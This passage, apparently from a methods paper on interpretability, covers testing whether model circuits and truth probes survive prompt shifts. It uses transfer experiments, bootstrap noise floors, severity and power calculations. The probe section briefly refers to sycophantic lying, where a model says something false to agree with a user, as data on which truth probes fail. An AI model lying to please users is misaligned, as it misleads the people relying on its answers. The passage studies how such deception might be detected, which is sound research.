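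Calderon and colleagues argue that challenge sets, by contrast, which select examples because models find them hard, make models look less robust than they are under natural shifts. When they ordered natural shifts by difficulty, the hardest ones had very large source drops and much smaller target drops, although the two averages were equal over all shifts. A failure on a challenge set may therefore reveal a real weakness, but it is weak evidence of how often that weakness matters in use. This matters less for an invariance test, since one well-chosen failure is enough to refute a rival explanation.

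### Why natural pairs cannot identify the cause

A change in a model's performance also may not show whether an explanation of its behavior still holds. On the prompts where both names occur twice, GPT-2 small's performance falls only slightly, but the explanation that it drops every repeated name fails completely. Conversely, the model often gets the three-person prompts wrong, but an explanation that correctly predicted its mistakes would pass.

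Two natural prompt sets usually differ in many ways at once. Later prompts in WildChat are longer than earlier ones, contain more formatting instructions, and may be harder. If an explanation fails on the later prompts, any of these changes could be responsible. If it passes, the cue that a rival explanation relies on may have stayed the same despite the large overall distance, or the effects of two changes may have cancelled out.

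More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the correlation between distance and failure, but it would not separate these possibilities. Matching the sets on properties such as length or difficulty helps, but researchers can match only the properties they have thought to measure. To attribute a failure to a cue, we have to change that cue and keep everything else in the prompt fixed.

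## Controlled experiments on circuits and probes across prompt variants

Rai and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on circuits, for which they wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven of indirect object identification, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists items and the boxes that hold them, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the item in a given box. In sequence completion, the model has to continue a list of names that it has already seen.

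These experiments compared two variants only if the variants differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the order of the names or the kind of label, so that a failure could be attributed to that change. Each shift was described by its kind rather than by a distance between the prompts.

The models were GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each tested only on tasks it could do. For every variant, Rai and colleagues found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. Their discovery method uses gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the right answer, and keeps the top 5% of edges. To test transfer from variant $i$ to variant $j$, they compared two circuits on the same test prompts $D_j$:

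$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

Here $f$ is faithfulness, $C_j$ is the circuit found on variant $j$, and $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$. A large shortfall $\Delta$ means that $C_i$ is much less faithful than $C_j$ on variant $j$.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
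| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. Most researchers, however, test an explanation in only one direction, from the prompts where they found it to new ones. Of the 272 one-directional tests here, 172 (63%) passed. Among the 93 pairs with at least one failure, a test in a randomly chosen direction would still pass 46% of the time. These totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for three quarters of the pairs.

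### The bootstrap noise floor

Faithfulness varies with the choice of test prompts, so a small shortfall may be sampling error. Rai and colleagues estimated this error for each variant by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data they already had:

1. Draw two samples of test prompts, with replacement, from the variant's own test set.
2. Measure the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each sample, and take the absolute difference.
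3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the value that 95% of the differences stay below.

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness. Floors were lowest for addition on Llama, at 1.3 to 3.1 points, and highest for entity binding on Qwen, where they reached 21.9 points.

A pass is also weaker evidence when the floor is higher. If the true shortfall equals the floor, the test detects it only about half the time. For 80% power, the shortfall must be about 1.4 times the floor, assuming the errors in the two scores are normal, independent and equally large. That is 8 points at the median floor but 31 at the highest, so a circuit could lose a quarter of its faithfulness on the noisiest variant and still have a good chance of passing.

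The floor does not cover variation in the circuit itself. Circuits found on two separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard edge overlap of only 0.58. (Two random sets of edges would have an overlap of 0.026.) A new batch of discovery prompts might therefore produce a circuit that transfers better or worse, which may explain some of the recorded failures.

Rai and colleagues dropped another pair, in which colours replaced the letters on the boxes, because its floor was about 122 points. Qwen's score on those prompts barely differed from the empty baseline, so computing faithfulness meant dividing by almost zero. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in single prompts. For one prompt, unfaithfulness, $|1-f|$, was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 with a larger circuit. They attribute such extremes to prompts where the full model's own effect is close to zero, rather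 than to missing edges. The denominator is therefore worth checking before interpreting a failed test.

### From the first item to the eighth

Eight of the entity-binding variants share an eight-item template and differ only in which item the question is about. The table shows how well the circuit for the first position performed at each position on Qwen.

| Position of the item asked about | Faithfulness of the first position's circuit | Faithfulness of that position's own circuit | Shortfall |
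|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Suppose a researcher finds the first circuit and retests it on questions about the second item. Its score goes up, from 0.80 to 0.89, and the circuit passes. On questions about the eighth item, the same circuit scores 0.27. (The text of the paper describes this as a fall from 0.93, but according to its full table, 0.93 is the score of the eighth position's own circuit. The shortfall of 0.66 is right.)

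A test between neighbouring positions is weak because moving the question by one position barely changes the circuit, as measured by shared edges. Circuits for neighbouring positions share 0.60 to 0.76 of their edges, which is at least as much as two circuits from random halves of one variant. Circuits for positions 1 and 8 share 0.41.

The transfer from position 1 to position 2 would probably count as a failure by Rai and colleagues' criterion, because the shortfall of 0.22 is about as large as the highest noise floor. But that conclusion depends on treating a score of 1.11 as better than 0.89. Both circuits miss the ideal score of 1 by 0.11, so they would be equally good by Wu and colleagues' measure.

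The results also show that extrapolating from mild shifts can be misleading. The first circuit's score declines slowly over the first seven positions, and a straight line through those scores predicts about 0.65 at position 8, but the actual score is less than half that. The circuits for positions 2 to 6 also score only 0.29 to 0.63 on the last item, while the circuit for position 7 scores 0.82. Qwen may therefore process items near the end of the list differently, perhaps based on how recently they appeared.

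The researcher would not have seen the problem from any of the word measures. All eight sets draw their items and box labels from the same vocabulary, so their word frequencies match. Two prompts with the same list but different questions use the same words, so their Jaccard overlap is 1.0. Total variation distance does not help either, because if we record only the position asked about, every pair of sets is at distance 1, even when the positions are adjacent. The useful measure is the number of places between the two positions, but we can choose it only if we suspect that position is the cue.

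### Why a circuit may transfer in only one direction

When transfer works in only one direction, Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two may be different but overlap. They conclude that the mechanisms differ only when transfer fails in both directions, as it does for seven pairs.

A badly chosen circuit can also cause a one-way result. On Qwen, the circuit for lists of three items scored 0.41 on its own test prompts, and the circuits for all six other list lengths scored higher on those prompts. The three-item circuit also fell short by at least 0.26 on each of the other lengths. These six pairs therefore count as one-way transfers, but the most likely reason is that the discovery method found a poor circuit for three items.

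A circuit that does not work on the prompt variant where it was found is not worth testing on another. Rai and colleagues ran a simpler discovery method for comparison, and it produced many such circuits. Of its 59 circuits, 17 scored below 0.3 on their own variant, including four that scored zero or less. They warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from how those circuits transfer.

Whether a circuit passes an invariance test can depend on the method used to discover it. Two of their variants are like our sets A and C, with the receiver named first in one and the giver named first in the other. On GPT-2 small, the main method's circuit for receiver-first prompts scored 0.59 on those prompts and 0.52 on giver-first prompts. That drop is small, but 0.52 is well below the 0.85 that the circuit found on giver-first prompts scored there. With a method that ablates each edge directly,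 the receiver-first circuit scored 0.87 on receiver-first prompts and 0.54 on giver-first prompts, a drop large enough for any test that compares scores to detect. Both comparisons gave the circuit more opportunity to fail than a change of nouns would have, because they reversed the name order.

Replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" did more damage, causing failures in both directions on all three models. On GPT-2 small, the two circuits shared only 30% of their edges. To a human reader, the task is the same with different labels. One possible reason for the failures is that the model now has to output a letter after the word "Person" instead of a name.

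Comparing the circuits' edges cannot replace the retest. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. On Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers shared 0.36 of their edges, yet on the other's prompts each scored the same as the native circuit. On Qwen, the circuits for positions 4 and 8 shared 0.48 of their edges but failed to transfer in either direction.

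### Pooled prompts and clusters of prompts

Some researchers find a circuit on a mixture of templates, hoping it will be more general. Rai and colleagues show that a good score on every template may then be very weak evidence of generality. On Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on equal numbers of prompts from both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

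A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks' prompts mostly combined the circuits found on each task separately. Across all the mixtures tested, 88% to 99% of its edges came from at least one of the two separate circuits. On GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture with only 30% indirect-object prompts still did 88% as well on that task as a circuit found on indirect-object prompts alone. Pooling does not always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. With the simpler discovery method, one mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

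An invariance test should therefore not use the second environment to find the circuit. Otherwise the circuit can pass because it contains a separate mechanism for each environment.

Rai and colleagues also tried to define the environments by how the model processed the prompts. They recorded which edges contributed to the answer on each prompt, then clustered the prompts by these records. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one of the two variants, compared with 50% under random assignment. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. The method can therefore find large differences in processing that someone reading the prompts would miss, but probably not subtle ones.

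### Different templates, different edges

Wu and colleagues studied variation between templates by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, all for a single task but written in several templates. They fixed the size of the circuits so that their average unfaithfulness was below 0.2, then calculated the overlap between every pair of circuits.

One of the tasks was subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the table" with a plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task formed two clearly separate groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and number-comparison tasks, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

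This is a much sharper division than Rai and colleagues found, where average overlaps within a task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. The tasks differ, and so do the methods, which could explain some of the gap. Averaging over 600 prompts keeps the edges that matter to many of them, while circuits for single prompts can also differ because of individual words.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. The overlaps alone do not prove this, since two circuits with few edges in common may still work on each other's prompts. The addition circuits on Llama, for example, had a low overlap but transferred perfectly. One of their interventions is better evidence. They patched one prompt's circuit, which should encourage plural verbs, into another prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

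They also asked whether training a model with most of its weights set to zero would force it to use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between circuits for different tasks, which reached a level comparable to the overlap between templates of one of the tasks. Without this comparison, the rise in overlap between templates would have looked like evidence for a shared mechanism. Cross-task overlap works like a random-split baseline in reverse, since it shows how similar two circuits can be when they should have little in common.

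### An early test of the indirect-object circuit

In 2024, Nainani and colleagues retested the best-known circuit on prompts designed to make its explanation fail. One variant, described earlier, includes "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice. A second variant adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary is mentioned three times and John twice.

| Prompts | Full model's logit gap | Circuit's logit gap | Faithfulness |
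|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.895 |
| Receiver named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.285 |
| Receiver named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.586 |

A test that only requires faithfulness to stay high would pass the circuit both times, even though the circuit now far outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. That is also a failure, so a test should reject scores well above 1 as well as scores well below it.

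Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation. Some heads in the circuit detect repeated names, and the original analysis gave them only one input, the second mention of the giver. Mean ablation cuts the paths from every other word, so these heads can detect only the giver's name as repeated. The circuit therefore always suppresses the giver and outputs the receiver. In the full model, which keeps these paths, one of the heads that suppress names divides its attention between both repeated names.

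When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two variants, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the edges in common. Most heads also attended to the same words. The researchers take this as evidence that the circuit generalises well. That is reasonable for the list of components, but not for the three-step rule that explains what they do, because the rule fails on these prompts.

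Rai and colleagues later used a similar variant, in which Mary is talking on the phone. Their circuit for ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.61 on it, close to the native circuit's 0.56, and did not outperform the model. The problem probably did not recur because their circuits consist of connections between components and do not specify which word each path starts from. The same change of prompts can therefore test different things, depending on how the researcher defines and ablates the circuit.

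### What three published passes could have exposed

Three papers report that a circuit persisted when the data changed. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with new nouns, new names and a new sentence frame. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) checked whether a model used the same heads after its training text changed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) tested a circuit for subject-verb agreement on several sentence structures. For each change, the table lists a rival explanation that the change could have exposed and one that it could not.

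| Study | What changed | Rival that could have failed | Rival that would have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munigety | 14 nouns for places and objects | The head needs a familiar noun such as "store" | The model drops whichever name is repeated |
| Munigety | The sentence frame | The head needs the original wording | The model drops whichever name is repeated |
| Xu | Training text, from one English web collection to another | The heads depend on patterns peculiar to the first collection | The heads depend on patterns common to English web text |
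| Yao and colleagues | The words between subject and verb | The circuit works only across a prepositional phrase | The circuit works only without an added adverb |

Munigety used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, here with the same structure but different names. If the copied activation carries the answer, the model's preference moves towards the first prompt's answer, and a recovery of 1 means it moves all the way. Copying the output of only the tenth head in the tenth layer gave a recovery of 1.02 on the original prompts.

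Munigety then replaced seven places and seven objects with others, such as "museum" and "key", and the recovery was 1.07. This is the same kind of shift as from set A to set B, and the result rules out an explanation that depends on particular nouns. The original prompts already mixed both name orders, so they could expose "copy the first name" without any shift. But the giver's name is the repeated one in every prompt, so parent activation fails, and we can't determine by changing nouns whether the model relies on who gives or on which name is repeated.

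The new frame was "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed an apple to". Recovery was 0.96, so the head still carried the answer. Munigety found a second explanation of the same model less stable, that particular features of a sparse autoencoder represent particular names as receivers. Ten such features fired almost as strongly under the new frame as before, but ablating a feature lowered the logit gap by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 on the original prompts. For the feature tied to the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

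Under the same shift, therefore, the head passed, and the features passed as detectors but failed as causes. The size of the failure is uncertain because the average effect on the original kind of prompt was 0.67 in a separate test in the paper, rather than 0.89. For Sid, the effect is 0.34 in another table, rather than 0.85. A noise floor like the one Rai and colleagues used would show how much of the decline is sampling error.

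GPT-2 small also solved the task perfectly with eight names that the autoencoder had not seen in training, such as Anna and Mark, but none of the ten selected features was the most active one for any of them. For each name, the most active feature was one of three others, and one of these three responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The claim that each name has its own feature may therefore describe the 16 names in the training prompts rather than how the model represents names in general.

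### The same heads after new training text

Xu studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. When a token occurs for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time. The model had 124 million parameters and was trained first on FineWeb, a collection of English web text, and then on another collection, OpenWebText. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave the correct position at least 50 times the attention that position would get if attention were spread evenly.

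The same five heads met this threshold before and after the switch, for a Jaccard overlap of 1.00, and the strength of their response stayed roughly constant. Unlike the other shifts in this section, this one changed the training data and kept the test sequences the same. Those sequences were artificial, so the experiment measures how stable the heads are but doesn't test whether they explain the model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt.

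Xu concedes that the shift was mild. Both collections are English web text, and the second phase was short and began when the model was already well trained. Code, scientific text or other languages might cause a drift that this test could not detect.

A separate experiment in the paper shows that the general approach can detect a change of heads. Xu trained six small models with the same architecture on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and taught them to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Ablating four heads identified in one model cut its accuracy from 84% to 15%. Ablating the four heads identified in a second model, but in the first model, left its accuracy at 84%. Changing the random seed therefore changed which heads mattered. This is a rough positive control, but only for a much larger shift than the change of training text.

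Yao and colleagues found that the heads behind a behaviour can also change during ordinary training. Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model, learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of training. At that point, two heads in its last layer carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later, a head in an earlier layer took over, although accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 94.8%. In ten smaller models, the three most important heads at the end of training were never the same three as at the early checkpoint. Xu's heads might be more stable because they do a simpler job, or because the training text changed late, after most of the reorganisation.

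### An agreement circuit and one adverb

The final circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b has 18 neurons and one attention head. They found it using sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "key", not "cabinet". They then measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when average values replace the circuit's activations. Sufficiency is how far the prediction moves towards the other verb when the circuit's activations come from the matching sentence about "keys".

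| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause about the object | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

These results are good, and the Wikipedia sentences make them more convincing because those sentences vary in many unplanned ways. All the sentence pairs differ in subject number, the property the circuit is supposed to carry. The original set also balances singular and plural distractors, so a circuit that agreed with the nearest noun would do badly on it.

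The necessity test was somewhat easier on the new sentences than it looks. For the original template, the average activations came from separate training sentences. For the other templates, Yao and colleagues calculated new averages on the test sentences themselves. If typical activations differed between templates, recalculating the averages would hide the difference. The sufficiency measure does not use averages, so it does not have this problem.

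The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. Most measures of overall distance would rate this a much smaller change than the move from artificial templates to Wikipedia, but only the adverb revealed a limit of the explanation. The cause may be the last word before the verb, because that is where the attention head delivers its information and where eight of the 18 neurons act. We could check this by moving the adverb earlier in the sentence. If the circuit recovered, the last word would be the likely cause.

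### Probes that read truth or expectation

Probes can fail in the same way. Ying and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements and tested them on other kinds of data. Transfer among five types of truth was nearly perfect. On sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to agree with the user, the AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. One probe trained on expectation-inverted data, in which an instruction reverses what the user expects to hear, had an AUC of about 0.28.

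An AUC of 0.28 is worse than guessing. The probe ranked a random false statement above a random true one 72% of the time, so it detected something inversely related to truth. An obvious candidate is whether the user expects the statement. In ordinary questions and answers, people expect the truth, so a probe that detects expectation looks like one that detects truth.

Moving from one type of truth to another leaves the connection between truth and the user's expectation intact. The near-perfect transfer among the five types is therefore good evidence that the probe isn't limited to one subject, but weak evidence that it doesn't detect expectation. An instruction that reverses what the user expects may change only a few words, but it breaks the connection. In OoD-Bench's terms, a new topic is mostly a diversity shift, and the reversed instruction is a correlation shift.

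### Why weighting by covariance predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also tried to predict transfer from the probes' directions. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variance in how well they transferred. A version weighted by the covariance of the activations, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98%.

A short calculation shows why the weighting matters so much. Let $w_1$ be the weights of a probe from the first environment and $w_2$ those of a probe from the second. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations in the second environment, measured separately within the true and the false statements and assumed to be the same for both. The weighted similarity is

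$$\rho=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' readings among statements of the same class. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out $\Sigma$, so it treats the activations as if they varied equally in every direction.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the two probes have weight vectors (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.98, but their small weights have opposite signs and apply to the coordinate that varies most. The two coordinates therefore contribute −1 and +1 to $w_1^\top\Sigma w_2$, so $\rho$ is 0 and the probes' readings are uncorrelated.

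We can go from $\rho$ to the AUC if the activations are normally distributed. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of true and false statements in the second environment. The best linear probe there has weights $w_2=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Suppose it separates the two classes by $d$ standard deviations of its reading. The transferred probe separates them by

$$\frac{w_1^\top\Delta}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1}}=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1}}=\rho\,d$$

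and its AUC is $\Phi(\rho\,d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $d=3$, the native probe has an AUC of 0.98. A transferred probe with $\rho=0.9$ has 0.97, one with $\rho=0.06$ has 0.55, and one with $\rho=-0.27$ has 0.28. These are the kinds of result that Ying and colleagues observed, from near-perfect transfer to a reversed probe.

The calculation also makes the figure of 98% less surprising, because in this simple model $\rho$ and the quality of the native probe completely determine the AUC. The weighted similarity is therefore almost another way of writing the transfer score. It helps explain why a probe failed, but we cannot use it to judge in advance whether a new environment is different enough for a test.

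Calculating $\rho$ requires $w_2$, and training $w_2$ requires labelled examples from the second environment. With those labels, we could measure the first probe's AUC directly. We can calculate a distance between prompt sets before running the test because it requires only the prompts or their activations, but it doesn't account for the labels. If the activations had the same distribution in both environments but the labels were swapped, every distance between the activation distributions would be 0, while $\rho$ would be −1. With $d=3$, the first probe's AUC would fall from 0.98 to 0.02.

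### Comparing tests of probe robustness

Munigety's features can also serve as probes, since each one should indicate that a particular person is the receiver. All ten had an AUC of 1.00 on the original prompts, with new nouns, and under the new sentence frame. Compared with the AUC of 0.55 that Ying and colleagues found for sycophantic lying, these probes look very robust.

The comparison is misleading because the two tests were not equally hard. Munigety compared prompts in which a given person was the receiver with prompts that did not mention that person. A feature that responded to the name in any role would also get an AUC of 1.00, with or without the shift. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy test, the expected answer differed from the true answer, so the test could rule out the rival explanation.

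We have some evidence that the features detect more than the name. On the original prompts, each name had a feature whose activation averaged 30 to 52 when that person was the receiver and 0 to 7 when they were the giver. An informative robustness test would repeat this comparison under the new frame, keeping the name in every prompt and changing only its role.

AUC also doesn't measure whether a fixed threshold still works. In another test, Munigety evaluated the features as practical alarms, and their false-positive rate doubled under each shift. A probe can still rank prompts correctly when all its readings rise, but a threshold chosen in the first environment then produces more false alarms in the second.

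## How to calculate and report the minimum informative shift

Munigety's features seemed more robust than Ying and colleagues' probes, but the features had an easier test. Power, the probability that a test would reject the rival explanation, measures how hard the test is, which no distance between prompt sets does. The minimum informative shift is the smallest change in the cue that gives the test a chosen power, such as 80%. We can calculate it once we choose the power and the number of prompts.

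### Why no single threshold can work

No single threshold for the shift between prompt sets, such as 70% domain classifier accuracy or a fixed value of MMD or cosine distance, can be right for every invariance test. The shift needed depends on how strongly the rival relies on the cue, how noisy the score is, and how many prompts we have, and these metrics don't measure any of those factors.

*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) gives a simple example of how much the strength of evidence depends on the alternative hypothesis. Suppose we claim that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is enough to rule out the alternative that all swans are black, but it is very weak evidence against the alternative that fewer than 80% are white, which we would need a large sample to test.

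A threshold on classifier accuracy would also accept some uninformative shifts and reject some informative ones. Adding a fixed phrase to every prompt in one set lets a classifier separate the sets with 100% accuracy, but doesn't make "copy the first name" any more likely to fail. In the example below, a change in the cue is informative enough even though no classifier can exceed 54% accuracy.

### Severity

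The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data that agree with a claim do not support it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little or no ability to find a flaw. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". Testing "copy the first name" on sets A and B is a clear case, because both sets have the same word order.

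In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) say that a hypothesis passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Severity is similar to power, but we calculate severity from the result we got, while we calculate power from the test's rejection threshold before we see any data.

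In their numerical example, a test of whether a mean is at most 12 has a standard error of 0.2 and rejects if the sample mean exceeds 12.4. The sample mean is 12.3, so the test does not reject. The conclusion that the true mean is at most 12.1 has a severity of only 0.16, because a sample mean above 12.3 would occur 16% of the time if the true mean were 12.1. The conclusion that the true mean is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997. Similarly, passing an invariance test can rule out a large drop in the score without ruling out a small one.

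Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's measure ignores the competing hypotheses. They use her example of a water plant whose leaking cooling system may be discharging dangerously hot water. The average measured temperature is 152 degrees with a standard error of 1, and 153 would be an emergency. The claim that the water has reached 153 has a severity of only 0.16, so by her measure the data don't support it. The severity is still 0.16 if the normal temperature is 100 degrees instead of 150, though a reading of 152 would then be alarming.

 

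The objection is valid for invariance tests, and we can answer it by calculating how well the proposed explanation and its rival each predict the result.

Glymour raises a more technical problem in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*. If the rival is true, the severity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. A researcher who accepts every claim with a severity of at least 0.9 would therefore accept a false one 10% of the time. Glymour proposes raising the threshold as the sample grows. The problem is less serious if a pass also requires that the score not drop significantly, because for a fixed shift in the cue, the chance of meeting that requirement when the rival is true falls to 0 as we add prompts.

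### A worked calculation

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a circuit seems to find the right name but in fact relies on a cue. It scores 1 on every prompt with the cue and 0.2 on every prompt without it. If the cue occurs in a share $p$ of set A and a share $q$ of set B, the expected gap between the average scores is

$$g=(1-0.2)(p-q)=0.8\,(p-q)$$

The score takes only two values, so its variance is $0.64\,p(1-p)$ in set A and $0.64\,q(1-q)$ in set B. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation gives the number of prompts needed in each set:

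$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.64\,p(1-p)+0.64\,q(1-q)\big]}{g^2}$$

Let the cue occur in 95% of set A. The table shows three possible versions of set B.

| Cue in set B | Expected gap | Power with 200 prompts per set | Prompts per set for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.016 | 13% | about 2,200 |
| 87% | 0.064 | about 80% | about 200 |
| 45% | 0.40 | nearly 100% | about 10 |

With 93%, the wrong circuit passes 87% of the time. If a correct one passes 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the correct circuit by only 0.95/0.87, or 1.09.

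To find the minimum informative shift for a given number of prompts, we solve the same formula for the difference $\Delta=p-q$. The factor of 0.64 cancels:

$$\Delta_{min}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}},\qquad q=p-\Delta_{min}$$

Since $q$ depends on the answer, we can try values until the two sides are equal. With 200 prompts, this happens at about 0.08, so the cue has to fall by about 8 percentage points, from 95% to 87%.

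The approximation is poor for very small samples. Ten prompts from set A will often all contain the cue. Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on the normal approximation, has only about 53% power at 45% with ten prompts per set, and about 94% with 20 per set.

The score usually varies for reasons unrelated to the cue, which adds to both variances. The next table shows how the minimum informative shift changes. Its last column gives the highest possible accuracy of a domain classifier whose only input is the cue.

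| Rival's score without the cue | Standard deviation from other causes | Prompts per set | Minimum informative shift | Best accuracy from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 19 points | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 200 | 8 points | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2,000 | 2 points | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 200 | 14 points | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 200 | 43 points | 72% |

The last two rows have the same noise and number of prompts. The required shift triples because the rival in the last row loses only 0.2 without the cue.

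These figures also assume independent prompts. If 200 prompts come from ten templates, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. The minimum informative shift in our first example then rises from 8 to about 15 points. The template often fixes a cue such as word order, so the correlation can be 1. In that case, the effective sample size for a claim about new templates is ten.

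When we can label the cue in each prompt, we can group the prompts by whether they contain it instead of relying on the averages of the two sets. In the 93% case, about 10 prompts in set A and 14 in set B lack the cue. The wrong circuit scores 0.2 on these prompts and 1 on the rest, so comparing the two groups would expose it, even though comparing the set averages did not. If we are writing the prompts ourselves, removing the cue from half or all of set B is even better.

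Severity is also useful once we have the result. Suppose we test 200 prompts per set and the score does not drop at all. If the cue fell to 93%, the claim that the drop is smaller than the wrong circuit predicts has a seemingly good severity of 0.80, but the result is only 1.4 times as likely under a correct circuit as under the wrong one, assuming equal sampling error. If the cue fell to 87%, the severity is 0.998 and the result is about 54 times as likely under the correct circuit. The 93% case illustrates van Dongen and colleagues' objection and is a good reason to report the likelihood ratio as well as the severity.

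### Naming the rival and measuring its cue

We first name a rival and its cue, and estimate how much the rival's score falls without the cue. We can get this estimate from a few prompts written for the purpose, as long as we leave them out of the final test. Then we measure how often the cue occurs in each environment, along with at least one overall distance between the environments.

A pass never rules out every wrong explanation, because there may be some that nobody has thought of. Reading the prompts, or checking what a domain classifier uses after we strip the templates, can suggest more cues to test. We need to calculate the minimum informative shift separately for each cue, because a shift that is large enough for word order may be far too small for sentence length.

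We can sometimes show that a test is too weak to rule out any rival hypothesis, even ones we haven't named. If we make set B by editing 5% of the prompts in set A, the total variation distance between the sets is at most 0.05, so the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05.

### Placing the shift between two baselines

A raw distance is easier to interpret alongside two reference values, one from random samples of the same environment and one from two environments that clearly differ. For the cue, the lower reference is 4.3 points, because two random samples of 200 prompts from set A differ in how often the cue occurs by less than that about 95% of the time. The change from 95% to 93% is therefore within random variation, while a change of 8 points is well outside it.

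For overall distance, Seegmiller and Preum's MAUVE scores provide both references, random samples and prompts from different places. The average score for different user groups is 38% of the way from the random-sample score to the score for different places. This describes the shift well enough, but it does not replace a power calculation.

### Positive controls

A calculated power may be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. A positive control checks them by putting a deliberately wrong explanation through the same test. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and suggests trying the method on systems whose design we already know. In a small model built around a known computation, we could measure how often the test passes the right explanation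 and a wrong one, although these rates may differ in an ordinary trained model.

Three controls are practical for most models:

- **A random circuit of the same size** should have a low score. If it scores well, the ablation is probably leaving the answer intact outside the circuit.
- **Another task's circuit** is a more demanding check, because its components do something useful. Rai and colleagues' addition circuit failed on entity binding, so their faithfulness score passes this check for that pair of tasks.
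- **A cue-based probe** reads only the cue, such as which name comes first, and predicts the answer from it. It should do well in set A and fail in set B.

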